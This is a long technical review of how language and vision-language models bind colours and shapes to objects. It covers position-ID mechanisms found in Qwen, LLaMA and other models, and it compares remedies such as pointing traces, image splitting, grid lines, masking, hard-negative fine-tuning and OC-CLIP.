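Researchers first found such an index in language models that read only text. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA-30B short passages saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city each person lived in. They proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract tag, or binding ID, and adds one half to the person's vector and the other to the country's. The *k*th person's vector is *p* + *b*ₖ and the *k*th country's is *q* + *c*ₖ, where *p* and *q* represent the names, and *b*ₖ and *c*ₖ are the two halves of the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose half matches Bob's.

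To test this, they estimated the difference between the second and first countries' tags by averaging over 500 samples. They added this difference to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the tags without changing the countries. The model then gave the original answer at most 3% of the time, down from at least 99%. Swapping the people's tags had the same effect. Swapping both pairs of tags restored accuracy to at least 97%, as it should if only the match between tags matters. Random changes of the same size made almost no difference.

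A tag encodes more than a word's position in the passage. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the model's position information so that the two people's vectors swapped places, its answers stayed almost the same. Tags can also transfer between tasks. In passages with three pairs, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the question about capitals, compared with 88% for tags from the capitals task itself and 33% for guessing. But tags that are close together are hard for a model to distinguish. As the researchers moved one of two tags towards the other in LLaMA-13B, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing between two answers.

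Text models don't always bind in this way. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models and found that looking up a pair by its order works well near the beginning and end of a passage but becomes unreliable in the middle. There, the models also use two other mechanisms, one of which matches the words themselves.

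### Position IDs in Qwen2-VL

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked for a similar index in Qwen2-VL-7B and found that it uses places in the picture. Suppose a picture has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the model has to continue the caption "This is an image with a red square and a". The right continuation is "blue". The language model gets there in three steps:

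1. In layers 15 to 17, the caption's words for the red square attend to that square in the picture and take up its location.
2. In layers 18 to 21, the last token of the caption attends mainly to the description of the previous object and works out where the next one is. Assouel and colleagues call the result a position ID.
3. In layers 21 to 27, the last token uses the position ID to attend to the patches at that place, and fetches the colour and shape it finds there.

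Each layer runs several attention calculations side by side. These are its heads, and each has its own queries, keys and values. To find the heads responsible for a step, the researchers took a head's output at the last token and replaced it with the same head's output for another picture. They scored the effect as

*s* = (*M*\*(*a*\*) − *M*\*(*a*)) − (*M*(*a*\*) − *M*(*a*))

where *a* is the original answer and *a*\* is the answer they expected if the head had the proposed role. *M* is the model's score for a word before the replacement, and *M*\* is its score afterwards.

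For the second step, the other picture showed the same two objects with their positions swapped. The missing object was still the blue circle, but now on the left. A head that carries its location should therefore direct the model to the left side of the original picture, where the red square is, and push the answer towards "red". For example, if the scores for blue and red were 8 and 3 before the replacement and 5 and 6 afterwards, *s* would be (6 − 5) − (3 − 8) = 6. A head that carried only the colour would have no effect, because the missing object was blue in both pictures. Most of the high-scoring heads were in layers 18 to 21.

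For the third step, the other picture had a new object, such as a green triangle, in place of the blue circle. The location was the same, so heads that carry only a location should leave the answer unchanged, while heads that fetch attributes should push it towards "green". Most of the attribute-fetching heads were in layers 21 to 27.

Another experiment tested whether the place really selects the colour. The researchers showed the model four objects in a two-by-two grid, each with its own colour and shape, and asked for the colour of one shape. They calculated *D*, the average difference between the image keys at places *A* and *B* over many pictures, and then changed the keys of the two objects to

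*K*ₐ′ = *K*ₐ + *D* and *K*ᵦ′ = *K*ᵦ − *D*

This swaps the part of the keys that depends on place and leaves the part that depends on the object unchanged. If the model were matching the word "square" directly to square patches at this stage, the swap should not change its answer. Changing the keys from layer 21 onwards made the model give the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of places. Changing them only in earlier layers was far less effective.

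### Newer and larger models

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, found much the same process in Qwen3-VL-8B. They showed the model a strip of four panels, each containing a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" At the word "star", 16 heads in layers 15 to 21 matched the word to a panel. The researchers replaced the outputs of these heads with their outputs from a run with a different picture and question. In 85.9% of cases, the model then gave the letter from the panel that had been right in the other run. The same change to random heads had this effect in at most 0.1% of cases.

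They also separated the effect of the question from the effect of the shapes' locations. When they replaced only the queries with those from the other run, the model usually answered the other question about the original picture (81.0%). When they replaced only the image keys, it usually answered the original question as though the shapes were arranged as in the other picture (83.1%). Using the other picture's values left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of cases, so these heads pass on a location rather than the letter there. A second group of heads carries the location to the position where the answer will appear, and a third uses it to fetch the letter.

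One version of the task required the model to combine colour and shape. The question was about "the red star", and the picture also contained a red circle and a blue star. The model always answered correctly. Changing the queries at the word "red" changed only the colour the model searched for in 78.6% of cases, and changing those at "star" changed only the shape in 85.9%. The model can evidently use both attributes to locate a single object, at least among four well-separated ones.

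The letter also reaches the answer by a second route, through the tokens between "star" and the answer. When the researchers stopped the letter-fetching heads from attending to the picture, 88.2% of the answers were still right. Accuracy fell to 2.6% only when they blocked both routes.

Gandikota and colleagues found the main groups of attention heads in Qwen3-VL models from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, and ran simpler tests on five models from other families. All five lost 69% to 80% of their answers when later tokens could not attend to the name of the shape. In LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL3 and Pixtral, transferring a single vector just before the answer redirected the model to the expected panel 65.5% to 84.0% of the time. The same transfer worked only 30.5% of the time in Gemma 3 and 38.5% in Idefics3, compared with 25% for picking a panel at random. These two models may spread the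 location over several tokens. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that VLMs add location vectors to the tokens for an object's name and then reason with those text tokens.

Places also help a model keep track of a list. When several panels contained the requested shape, Qwen3-VL-8B recorded how far along the strip it had got, such as "done up to panel 4", rather than relying on a count of its answers or a set of finished panels. If the next matching panel held the letter the model had just written, the model wrote that letter again in 95.8% of lists. An index based on place can therefore keep identical objects apart, unlike one based on their attributes.

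### When the lookup fails

A model that looks up colours by location can identify a colour correctly but still give the wrong answer because it used the wrong location. Assouel and colleagues tested this with grids of 9 or 16 objects and a caption that described all but one of them. In the scenes with shared attributes, the objects were all the combinations of three colours and three shapes in the 9-object grids, or four of each in the 16-object grids. The other scenes drew on nine colours and nine shapes, so no objects shared an attribute in the 9-object grids, but some had to in the 16-object grids.

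The position ID was weaker in the scenes with shared attributes. To restore it, the researchers replaced the last token's vector at layer 18 with an average vector from the more varied scenes in which the missing object was in the same place. The table shows how often the model described the missing object correctly.

| Objects | Attributes varied | Attributes shared | Attributes shared, position ID restored |
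|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Restoring the position ID recovered 5 of the 10 percentage points lost with nine objects and 11 of the 20 lost with 16. At least some of the errors therefore arose because the model had a poor representation of where to look.

There are two likely explanations for the half of the loss that the repair didn't recover. One is that the repair was crude. An average vector may not specify one of 16 places precisely, and heads in the next few layers could still read the weaker locations from the caption and partly undo the change. The other is that shared attributes also interfere with the third step, so that a model with the right position ID still picks up information from similar objects. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so position IDs could account for more than half of the loss, but they may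 not be the only weak point. Shared attributes don't explain all the errors either, since accuracy in the varied scenes fell from 0.99 to 0.79 as the number of objects rose from 9 to 16.

These errors may not be misbinding. The scenes with shared attributes contained every combination of their colours and shapes, so an illusory conjunction was impossible. If the missing object was a blue star and the model output "blue circle", it may have assigned the circle's shape to the star, or it may have selected the blue circle, which the caption had already mentioned. The improvement after restoring the position ID suggests that the model often selected the wrong object.

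Assouel and colleagues leave open why shared attributes weaken the position ID. Partial matches could be the reason, as in the search for a green L. With the made-up attention scores from that example, 96% of the attention from the words "red circle" would go to the red circle if nothing else in a 16-object scene were red or a circle. If three other objects were red and another three were circles, the figure would fall to 76%, and most of the remaining attention would go to those six objects. The words would then take up a mixture of locations, and Feng and Steinhardt's results suggest that a model will confuse indexes that are too close together.

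Some wrong answers occur because the model finds the right place in the picture but misreads the letter there. When Gandikota and colleagues first tried their task with all 26 letters, 61% of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors were letters that weren't in the picture, such as O for Q. In 97.6% of those cases, the attention heads that track where the model is looking were on the correct panel.

### Where the location comes from

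Assouel and colleagues showed that the language model uses locations, but not which part of the VLM supplies them. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* examines five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families and finds that the image encoder is usually the main source. Probes on the tokens entering the language model could identify almost perfectly whether an object was on the left, in the middle or on the right.

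The researchers then removed this information by replacing each coloured square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour shown alone in the centre of a picture, and the background tokens with those of an empty picture. In questions about three coloured squares, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% and Gemma 3 4B's from 98% to 57%, compared with 33% for guessing. Both models stayed above chance because their language models could partly rebuild the order of the squares in their middle layers. Pixtral's language model seemed to rebuild the order even when nothing had been removed, and it answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

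These findings fit the position-ID account and add an earlier stage to it. But the experiment mentioned earlier, in which the background had to be exchanged along with the squares, seems to conflict with this account, because Assouel and colleagues redirected the model by changing keys at the objects alone. The results may differ because Assouel and colleagues changed the keys throughout the layers that fetch attributes, while the other experiment exchanged the tokens at one layer and let the model continue normally. An unchanged background could then have restored some of the original locations. The questions in one experiment also named a shape, while those in the other described a square by its place beside another.

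### Position and content after visual training

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeing to Generalize* that training on pictures makes models rely less on position and more on content, which looks like the opposite result. They trained a small transformer on lists of colour–shape pairs, each followed by a second list that assigned an item to each shape. Given a colour, the model had to name the item assigned to the shape paired with that colour. Its accuracy was perfect with up to eight pairs but averaged 37.2% on longer lists. It had learned a shortcut based on order. If red was in the second pair, it looked for the item whose shape was also in the second pair, without combining red and the shape in one vector.

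After further training on pictures and then on text again, the model averaged 69.5% on the longer lists. It now mostly matched by content, copying each colour into the vector for its shape. Another version, trained on text with filler tokens between the pairs but no pictures, reached 57.5%, so experience with longer sequences explains only part of the gain.

Training on pictures may not account for all of the rest of the shift. Before the model saw any pictures, Buzeta and colleagues also trained it on a text task in which it had to name the shape that went with a colour, and the reverse. That task rewards the kind of binding they later observed. However, they found the same shift in three generations of released Qwen models. The ratio of content-based to position-based binding was 1.38 in Qwen2 and 1.50 in its vision-language version, 1.22 and 1.28 in Qwen2.5, and 1.82 and 2.46 in Qwen3.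 Only the last difference is large, and the released versions probably differ in more than their training on pictures.

The conflict with position IDs comes mostly from different meanings of "position". Buzeta and colleagues tested the models on text, where "position" means order in a sequence of words. They argue that pictures discourage the use of position because a red circle can appear anywhere. This holds across pictures, but within a single picture, a colour and a shape at the same place usually belong to the same object, and position IDs make use of this. The mechanism in Qwen2-VL also starts by matching content, linking the words "red square" to the red square in the picture. A model can therefore become better at matching content and still use places to fetch attributes.

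### Objects described by their relation to others

*The Dual Mechanisms* used a harder kind of question, which identifies an object only by its position relative to another. Given three coloured squares in a row, the model had to complete a sentence such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". The word "square" doesn't distinguish between the objects, because it fits all three.

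The researchers took the last token's vector from a run with different colours and a different direction, and transferred it into the original run. In Qwen2-VL-7B, a transfer at layers 20 to 22 made the model look to the other run's position but name the colour found there in the original picture. From layer 23 onwards, it named the other run's colour. All five models went through the same stages, at different layers. Qwen2-VL-7B also went through them when the squares lay on a diagonal and the question asked for the one "above and to the left". So once the model has worked out the relation, it seems to look up the colour in the usual way.

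But these questions barely test whether the model works out the relation. The reference object was always the middle one, so the square to its left was always the leftmost. A model could answer correctly by picking the leftmost square, without using the green square at all. InstaBind-Lite's questions about the car next to a named car are harder to answer with this shortcut, though they test only the model's answers, not how it reached them.

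The researchers also tested the models on photographs, asking, for example, whether a dog was to the left or right of a newspaper, and strengthened the position directions in all the image tokens. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's failures and 40.2% of Gemma 3 4B's, compared with 13.1% and 9.6% for random directions. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers chose the best strength separately for each question. With one fixed strength for every question, including those the models had already answered correctly, Qwen's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9%, but Gemma's rose only from 52.7% to 53.6% because new errors almost cancelled out the corrections. Clearer location information evidently helps Qwen, but none of these questions asked for a colour.

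When Gemma 3 4B reasoned in text first, it sometimes described the positions of both objects correctly but then answered about the wrong one. In one case it wrote that a giraffe was above a bird and answered "above", although the question was about the bird. The researchers did not test relations such as "between", or descriptions that contain one relation inside another.

### Objects that overlap

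Overlapping objects should be the hardest case for a lookup based on position, but none of these experiments included them. Assouel and colleagues gave each object its own block of patches, Gandikota and colleagues' main task gave each object its own panel, and the squares in the rows had gaps between them.

If a red square partly covers a blue circle, their locations are close together and some tokens contain parts of both. The position-ID account predicts that a model will swap their colours more often as their centres get closer, even if both colours remain easy to see. A blue disc inside a red ring is an extreme example, because the two have the same centre. A model might still separate them if its position IDs represented an object's whole area, not just a point. It could also use information about which patches belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues found this information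 in DINOv2's tokens but did not test whether a language model uses it to look up a colour.

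## What reduces the errors: looking at objects one at a time, and retraining

A remedy that works can also be evidence about the cause. If a model confuses objects because it processes them all at once, making it look at them one at a time should help. Retraining that rewards matching each attribute to the right object should help if the original training rarely did. But most remedies change several things together, so an improvement may fit more than one explanation.

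### Pointing to each object before answering

Haputhanthri and colleagues trained models to point to objects by writing their coordinates as text. When asked whether a picture contains a blue H, the model goes through the objects in a fixed order, writing each one's horizontal and vertical position, then its shape, then its colour. It stops and answers "true" as soon as it reaches a blue H, or "false" if it finds none.

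They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in this way on 2,000 pictures of 50 coloured letters each. The training target was always one of six combinations: a red L, a green T, a blue H, a purple E, a grey F or a black Γ. For comparison, they trained the same model to give only the answer. The test targets were ten other combinations of the same colours and shapes, such as a grey L or a blue F.

Both models were almost perfect when the picture contained one target. Pictures with between 2 and 50 copies of the target should be easier, but only the pointing model stayed accurate. Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that the direct-answer model had learned some statistical regularity of the training pictures rather than how to search.

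The test is less demanding than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the ten combinations were new only as targets. In the paper's example of a training trace, the model labels six blue Fs before reaching the target, a blue H. The results show that the model can search for a combination it has previously met as a distractor, but not that it can handle one it has never seen. Second, extra targets shorten the pointing model's search. If *k* of the 50 objects are targets in random places, the first one comes on average at position 51/(*k* + 1), which is about 26 for one target, 5 for ten and 1 for fifty.

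In the counting task, the models trained on 2,000 pictures of 6 to 10 objects each and then had to count 11 to 15 objects. The pointing model generalised well, even when the new pictures had more or less variety in colour and shape than the training pictures. The direct-answer model's accuracy fell to 0% on the larger counts.

That collapse is weak evidence about binding. The direct model's training answers were all between 6 and 10, so it may have learned never to answer 11. The pointing model numbers the objects as it writes them down, and its answer repeats the last number. A model can also count correctly without matching each colour to its shape. With photographs, the pointing model again did better than the direct model on counts above those in training, but both did poorly even with ten objects or fewer.

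### Labels, order and extra text

The comparison with direct answering has another weakness. For a picture of 50 objects with no target, the pointing model learns from a trace containing 200 pieces of information (two coordinates, a shape and a colour for each object), while the direct-answer model learns from one word. The pointing model may do better because it has many more labels to learn from, or because it can do more computation while it writes.

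Haputhanthri and colleagues tested several other versions to find out what mattered:

- a direct answer after longer instructions
- a row of dots before the answer, which adds text but no information
- the shape and colour of each object, with dots in place of the coordinates
- the shape and colour of each object, followed by its coordinates
- the usual trace, with the objects in random order.

The usual trace, with coordinates first and objects in a fixed order, did best. Long instructions did not rescue direct answering.

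The version with the coordinates last contains exactly the same labels as the usual trace, so extra labels can't explain why coordinates help more when they come first. More likely, writing the coordinates first fixes the location from which the model then reads the shape and colour. This matches the lookup that Assouel and colleagues found in Qwen2-VL, where the model works out a location before retrieving the attributes there. Writing the coordinates in effect puts the position ID into the text, where later steps can use it.

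The labels could still account for part of the advantage over direct answering. Researchers could measure that part by training a model on the same coordinates, shapes and colours, posed as separate questions, and then asking it to search or count without writing anything first.

### Search heads

A model could write coordinates one at a time while its attention stayed spread over the whole picture. Haputhanthri and colleagues checked this in Molmo-7B, an open VLM whose developers had trained it to point but had not trained its attention directly. For each point in a trace, they kept the patches that received more than 90% as much attention as the strongest patch, and calculated the centre of that attention. The horizontal position is

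*x* = Σ *x*ᵢ*A*ᵢ / Σ *A*ᵢ

where *A*ᵢ is the attention to patch *i* and *x*ᵢ is the patch's position. The vertical position works the same way. The centre moved from object to object and came closest to the written coordinates in layer 19.

They then replaced the attention map for one point with the map for another. In layer 19, this made the model more likely to write the other object's coordinates, so attention there helps control where the model points. A small set of heads in that layer, which the researchers call search heads, produced the effect.

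The replacements also showed how Molmo tracks how far it has counted. Given a later object's attention map, it skipped the objects in between. Given an earlier object's map, it continued from the farthest point it had reached, without recounting the objects in between. Gandikota and colleagues found a similar record of progress in Qwen3-VL when it listed letters from a strip of panels.

Qwen2.5-VL also has search heads. Its accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers blocked a few of them from attending to the picture, but blocking random heads made little difference. Moving attention from object to object isn't enough to count accurately, though. Qwen2.5-VL already did this to some extent before the pointing training, and it still counted extremely poorly when told to point.

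Campbell and colleagues predicted that ordinary fine-tuning could reduce binding errors only by replacing compositional codes with conjunctive ones, which would make the model generalise worse. The direct-answer model did generalise badly, but learning a shortcut would also cause this, without changing the codes. Haputhanthri and colleagues didn't compare the codes before and after training, so the prediction remains untested.

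### Splitting the picture

A simpler way to separate objects is to put them in different images. Campbell and colleagues tried this with 200 visual analogy problems. Each had a source pair of coloured shapes and two target pairs, and the model had to choose the target pair whose shapes and colours were related in the same way as the source pair's. For example, if the source objects had the same shape but different colours, so did the objects in the correct pair. The researchers showed the three pairs either together in one image or each in its own image.

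They also asked about the objects directly. In each table cell, the first figure is for the single image and the second is for the separate images.

| Model | Choosing the matching pair | Judging how two objects are related | Listing every object's features | Naming one feature of one object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4v | 91% → 99% | 80% → 91% | 85% → 100% | 95% → 98% |
| GPT-4o | 99% → 100% | 88% → 98% | 97% → 100% | 86% → 94% |
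| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% → 100% | 92% → 99% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56% → 60% | 84% → 89% | 100% → 100% | 81% → 83% |

Campbell and colleagues attribute the gains to less interference between objects, and GPT-4v's improvement in listing features fits that view. But separate images also make it easier to identify the object a question is about, which may explain some of the other gains. Gemini listed all the features correctly every time but got only 81% right when asked for one feature of one object. It could evidently read and pair the attributes, so its errors probably came from answering about the wrong object.

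Gemini's score on the analogies barely rose, which suggests that its main difficulty was comparing the pairs. Claude's score was already near the maximum. The split can't prevent every misbinding, since each image still contains two objects whose colours the model could swap.

These pairs are easy to split because software drew them and the place to separate them was known. In a photograph, a cut could go through an object, and answering a question about how two objects are related might require both parts.

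### Lines across the picture

*Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* keeps the picture whole but draws three horizontal lines across it, numbers the four bands from top to bottom, and tells the model to scan them in order. This method needs no training and only one query. The table compares results without and with the lines. The first three columns of scores come from generated 2D pictures.

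| Model | Search score | Counting | Errors per scene description | Counting in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 → 0.73 | 12.0% → 38.8% | 1.94 → 1.62 | 29.8% → 35.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.34 → 0.66 | 8.5% → 10.7% | 3.01 → 2.20 | 2.1% → 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.00 → 0.02 | 6.3% → 19.1% | 3.65 → 4.39 | 29.2% → 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.30 → 0.40 | 5.8% → 40.8% | 8.12 → 7.39 | 18.9% → 17.3% |

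The search score combines accuracy on pictures with the target, *P*, and on pictures without it, *A*:

2*PA* / (*P* + *A*)

A model that always answers "absent" scores zero. A model that rejected every picture without the target would score 0.48 if it found the target in 32% of the pictures that contained it, and 0.73 if it found it in 57%. GPT-4o's improvement could therefore come entirely from fewer misses. The lines might have helped it inspect every part of the picture or made it more willing to answer "present", and neither would require better binding.

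Descriptions come closer to testing binding, because the score counts wrong colours and shapes. The number of errors fell by 16% for GPT-4o and 27% for Claude, but rose by 20% for Llama. GPT-4o did not improve in 3D scenes. These figures still don't distinguish between colours taken from a neighbouring object and colours the model misread.

Qwen's large gain in counting was uneven. With the lines, it was right 45%, 59% and 77% of the time for 12, 16 and 20 objects, but only 13% and 10% for 14 and 18. The totals with higher accuracy here are multiples of four, the number of bands. A model that treated every band as holding the same number of objects would produce this pattern, although its 41% accuracy on ten objects needs another explanation.

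The researchers varied the lines for GPT-4o, and the effects differed by task. Removing the numbers from the bands lowered counting accuracy from 31.6% to 19.1%, close to the 16.9% it reached without any lines, but the search score only fell from 0.73 to 0.70. Vertical lines gave the best search score, 0.76, but did not improve counting. A grid improved search but made descriptions worse than they were without lines. If the lines worked by reducing interference between nearby objects, the grid should have improved descriptions the most, because it divides the picture into the smallest parts.

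Telling GPT-4o to "think step by step" was less effective than adding lines to the image on all four of the study's tasks. The researchers conclude that reasoning in text can't repair confused visual information. A test of one generic instruction on a 2024 model is weak evidence for that, and several newer models find nearly all the targets among 32 letters without any lines.

### Hiding everything else

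Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Slots*, used an object detector to find the objects each question mentioned and blacked out the rest of the picture. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present, this raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 78.7 to 81.9. On CV-Bench, which covers counting, spatial relations, depth and distance, its score rose from 79.3 to 80.2. LLaVA-1.5 gained about one point on each benchmark.

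They then tested whether the interference arose in the image encoder or the language model. They ran the original picture and the blacked-out one through the encoder separately, then gave the language model a mixture of tokens from the two. The mentioned objects are visible in both pictures, but their tokens from the blacked-out picture can't contain information from neighbouring objects. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL.

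| Tokens for the mentioned objects | Tokens for the rest of the picture | POPE | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 78.7 | 79.3 |
| Blacked-out picture | Original | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| Original | Blacked-out picture | 81.5 | 80.5 |
| Blacked-out picture | Blacked-out picture | 81.9 | 80.2 |

Cleaner object tokens raised scores by at most half a point. Removing the other objects' tokens gave nearly all of the benefit on POPE, even though the mentioned objects' tokens still came from the crowded picture. Dey and colleagues conclude that the interference arises mainly in the language model. For LLaVA-1.5 on CV-Bench, the two mixtures scored 65.0 and 65.2, which is too close to support that conclusion.

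POPE results also exaggerate the benefit. If the question is about an absent object and the detector correctly finds nothing, the whole image is blacked out, which makes "no" an easy answer. Neither benchmark directly tests whether hiding a red sphere stops a model from calling the blue cube red. Still, the results are consistent with the evidence that the encoder usually keeps the pairing in its spatial tokens and that models fail to track objects at a later stage.

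### What hard negatives teach a VLM

The other remedies change what a model learns. A hard negative is a wrong answer or caption made by a small change to the right one, such as replacing "left" with "right". Researchers have long used hard negatives to retrain embedding models. Chodavarapu tested what they teach a VLM, and separated five kinds of error:

- reporting an object that isn't there
- giving an object the wrong attribute
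- giving the wrong spatial relation
- giving the wrong count
- confusing roles, as in "the pants are wearing the man".

The benchmark, CompHall, has 2,860 questions about photographs and covers all of these except the first. Each question has a right answer, a "near" wrong one (such as the colour of another object in the photograph) and a "far" wrong one (such as an unrelated colour).

Before retraining, when the three models picked a wrong option, its colour was that of another object in the photograph 62% to 77% of the time, compared with 46% to 56% when a plain grey image replaced the photograph. Seeing the photograph therefore seems to have made the models more likely to pick colours it contained, as misbinding would. But only one model's preference was clear enough to rule out chance, and a model might pick a visible colour without first assigning it to a particular object.

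Chodavarapu fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Idefics2-8B on 1,996 of the questions. If *s*⁺ is the model's score for the right answer and *s*⁻ its score for a wrong one, the training penalises

max(0, 0.5 − *s*⁺ + *s*⁻)

averaged over the two wrong answers, so the right answer has to win by a margin of at least 0.5. The full loss also rewards the right answer by itself and for ranking above both wrong ones. In the original version, 97% of the positions that counted towards the score were placeholders for the image, not words of the answer. That version did serious damage, cutting LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on CV-Bench counting from 63.1% to 12.6%. The following results come from a corrected version that scores only the answer.

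| Question type | LLaVA-1.5, photograph | LLaVA-1.5, grey image | LLaVA-NeXT, photograph | LLaVA-NeXT, grey image | Idefics2, photograph | Idefics2, grey image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 73.3% → 72.4% | 50.5% → 54.3% | 79.0% → 79.0% | 51.4% → 56.2% | 73.3% → 79.0% | 52.4% → 59.7% |
| Spatial relation | 41.2% → 47.3% | 32.4% → 48.0% | 44.6% → 59.2% | 35.1% → 43.7% | 42.6% → 39.4% | 46.6% → 41.2% |
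| Counting | 32.4% → 32.6% | 30.2% → 25.7% | 36.7% → 42.0% | 24.5% → 23.7% | 38.8% → 39.8% | 30.9% → 39.3% |
| Roles | 71.0% → 79.6% | 74.2% → 80.6% | 77.4% → 77.4% | 80.6% → 76.3% | 87.1% → 83.9% | 87.1% → 90.3% |

These results give no evidence that the models got better at binding colours to objects. Two of the three didn't improve on colour questions. The third, Idefics2, gained 5.7 points with the photograph but 7.3 without it, so it probably learned which colours tend to be right. In all three models, the photograph contributed less to colour accuracy after training than before. The test had only 105 colour questions and the training set only 471, so a much larger training set might still help.

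The role questions are a poor test of vision, since models answer most of them correctly from a grey image. LLaVA-1.5's gain on spatial relations is not evidence of better vision either, because after training it did as well with the grey image as with the photograph. LLaVA-NeXT's spatial accuracy, however, rose much more with the photograph than with the grey image.

Chodavarapu then tested whether the gains carried over to CV-Bench, which has different photographs and questions. Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, so Chodavarapu asked each spatial question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. Guessing would score 50%.

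| Training questions | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 62.8% | 63.8% |
| All types | 60.8% | 85.9% | 69.8% |
| Spatial only | 64.5% | 87.1% | 68.7% |
| All except spatial | 57.6% | 66.1% | 66.1% |

The improvement transfers in all three models and comes mostly from spatial questions. To check whether the models had only learned particular words, Chodavarapu trained the LLaVA models on questions whose answer was always "left" or "right", with words such as "above" appearing only as wrong options. LLaVA-NeXT still improved from 65.4% to 78.8% on vertical relations, about two-thirds of the gain from full spatial training. Training on vertical relations transferred to horizontal ones to a similar extent. LLaVA-1.5 gained much less.

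The skill did not extend far beyond this format. On a test with true-or-false statements about spatial relations, the largest gain was about three points. Training on all question types did not improve any model's counting on CV-Bench. It also made LLaVA-1.5 more likely to report objects that were absent. On POPE's hardest questions, where "yes" is right half the time, the model's share of "yes" answers rose from 43% to 62%.

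The hard negatives may not have mattered. LLaVA-1.5 reached 51.3% on CompHall after training on the right answers alone and 51.5% with the full loss. Varying the type of question was therefore more informative than contrasting right answers with hard negatives. Training on questions about position can improve a model's judgements of position, but these experiments provide no evidence that it helps the model attach a colour to the right object.

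### Training models to separate objects

Object-centric training builds the separation of objects into the model. CLIP compares one vector for the picture with one for the caption. *Object-centric Binding in Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining* (Assouel, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) replaces this comparison in a modified version called OC-CLIP. A language model first splits a caption such as "a red apple to the left of a blue car" into the objects "red apple" and "blue car" and the relation between them. The text encoder then processes each phrase separately.

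Each phrase attends to the image patches, but the attention weights for each patch sum to one across the phrases, so more weight for one phrase leaves less for the others. Extra queries take up patches that the caption doesn't describe. This gives each phrase its own image vector, called a slot. The matching score combines the similarity between each phrase and its slot with a score for the relations. If someone swaps the colours in the caption, the model compares "blue apple" only with its own slot, so a blue car elsewhere in the image no longer raises the score for that phrase.

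One experiment tested this on generated pictures of animals with different textures. The models were trained on 70% of the possible pairs of animals, then had to choose between a correct caption and one with the textures swapped. On new pairs, with no swapped captions (hard negatives) in training, OC-CLIP was right 98% of the time and an ordinary CLIP model 66%. Adding swapped captions to the ordinary model's training raised its score to 88%. Handling new pairs of animals is easier than handling an animal with a texture it never had in training, which these tests didn't cover.

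The best version of OC-CLIP scored 88.9% on SugarCrepe's swapped attributes, against 72.4% for an ordinary CLIP model fine-tuned on the same kind of data and 77% for the best of the compared models trained with hard negatives. This supports the view that CLIP's matching step is a major source of its errors. Koishigarina and colleagues improved the same step with a linear map, but it failed on combinations absent from its training. OC-CLIP does not have to match whole-scene codes, but it will probably work only with the vocabulary it has learned. It also needs a reliable parser and has to recalculate its slots for each caption.

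*No Hard Negatives Required* (Pham, 2026) reports state-of-the-art results with a lighter change. The training matches short parts of captions, each about one concept, to image vectors pooled by attention, and the finished model needs no more compute to run. Pham argues that the encoders otherwise completely lose the information needed for binding. Probes have recovered that information from CLIP's image and caption vectors, which contradicts the claim, at least for simple scenes. Training on short phrases could still make the pairings much easier to match between image and caption.

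Separating objects has worked less well inside VLMs. Dey and colleagues built some VLMs on DINOv2's ordinary spatial tokens and others on slots from several published methods, which usually divide a picture into seven groups of patches without using text. With the Vicuna-7B language model, ordinary tokens scored 59.2% on CV-Bench. One slot method, FT-DINO, scored 55.5% with seven slots and 56.9% with 144, so the number of slots wasn't the main problem.

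The researchers then kept FT-DINO's groups but replaced each slot with the average of DINOv2's own tokens in that group. With seven groups, the score rose to 58.5%. This suggests that creating the slots discards information the language model needs. The result doesn't rule out object-centric designs that preserve the original tokens. OC-CLIP's slots also differ from FT-DINO's because the caption specifies what each one should represent.

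### Cost, new combinations and the errors removed

These remedies suit different situations, and few of the studies tested them on combinations that were truly new.

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence on new cases | Errors it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | Retraining, plus text for every object | Works for new targets that had appeared as distractors | Missed targets and miscounts |
| Splitting the picture | Choosing the parts in advance | Needs no training | Interference between groups and probably confusion over which object a question means |
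| Numbered lines | Almost none | Needs no training, but results vary by model and task | Mostly missed targets and miscounts |
| Hiding other objects | An object detector | Needs no training | Distraction by objects the question doesn't mention |
| Hard-negative fine-tuning | Labelled questions and retraining | Transfers to some new spatial words, strongly in one model | Errors about left, right, above and below |
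| OC-CLIP | Retraining and a caption parser | Works for new pairs of objects | Swapped attributes when matching captions |

Pointing has the best evidence for how it works, but it takes more steps with every added object. A picture of 50 objects can require 50 sets of coordinates and descriptions. Haputhanthri and colleagues also had to generate training traces separately for each task. They suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers without supplying the steps, might teach serial looking more generally.

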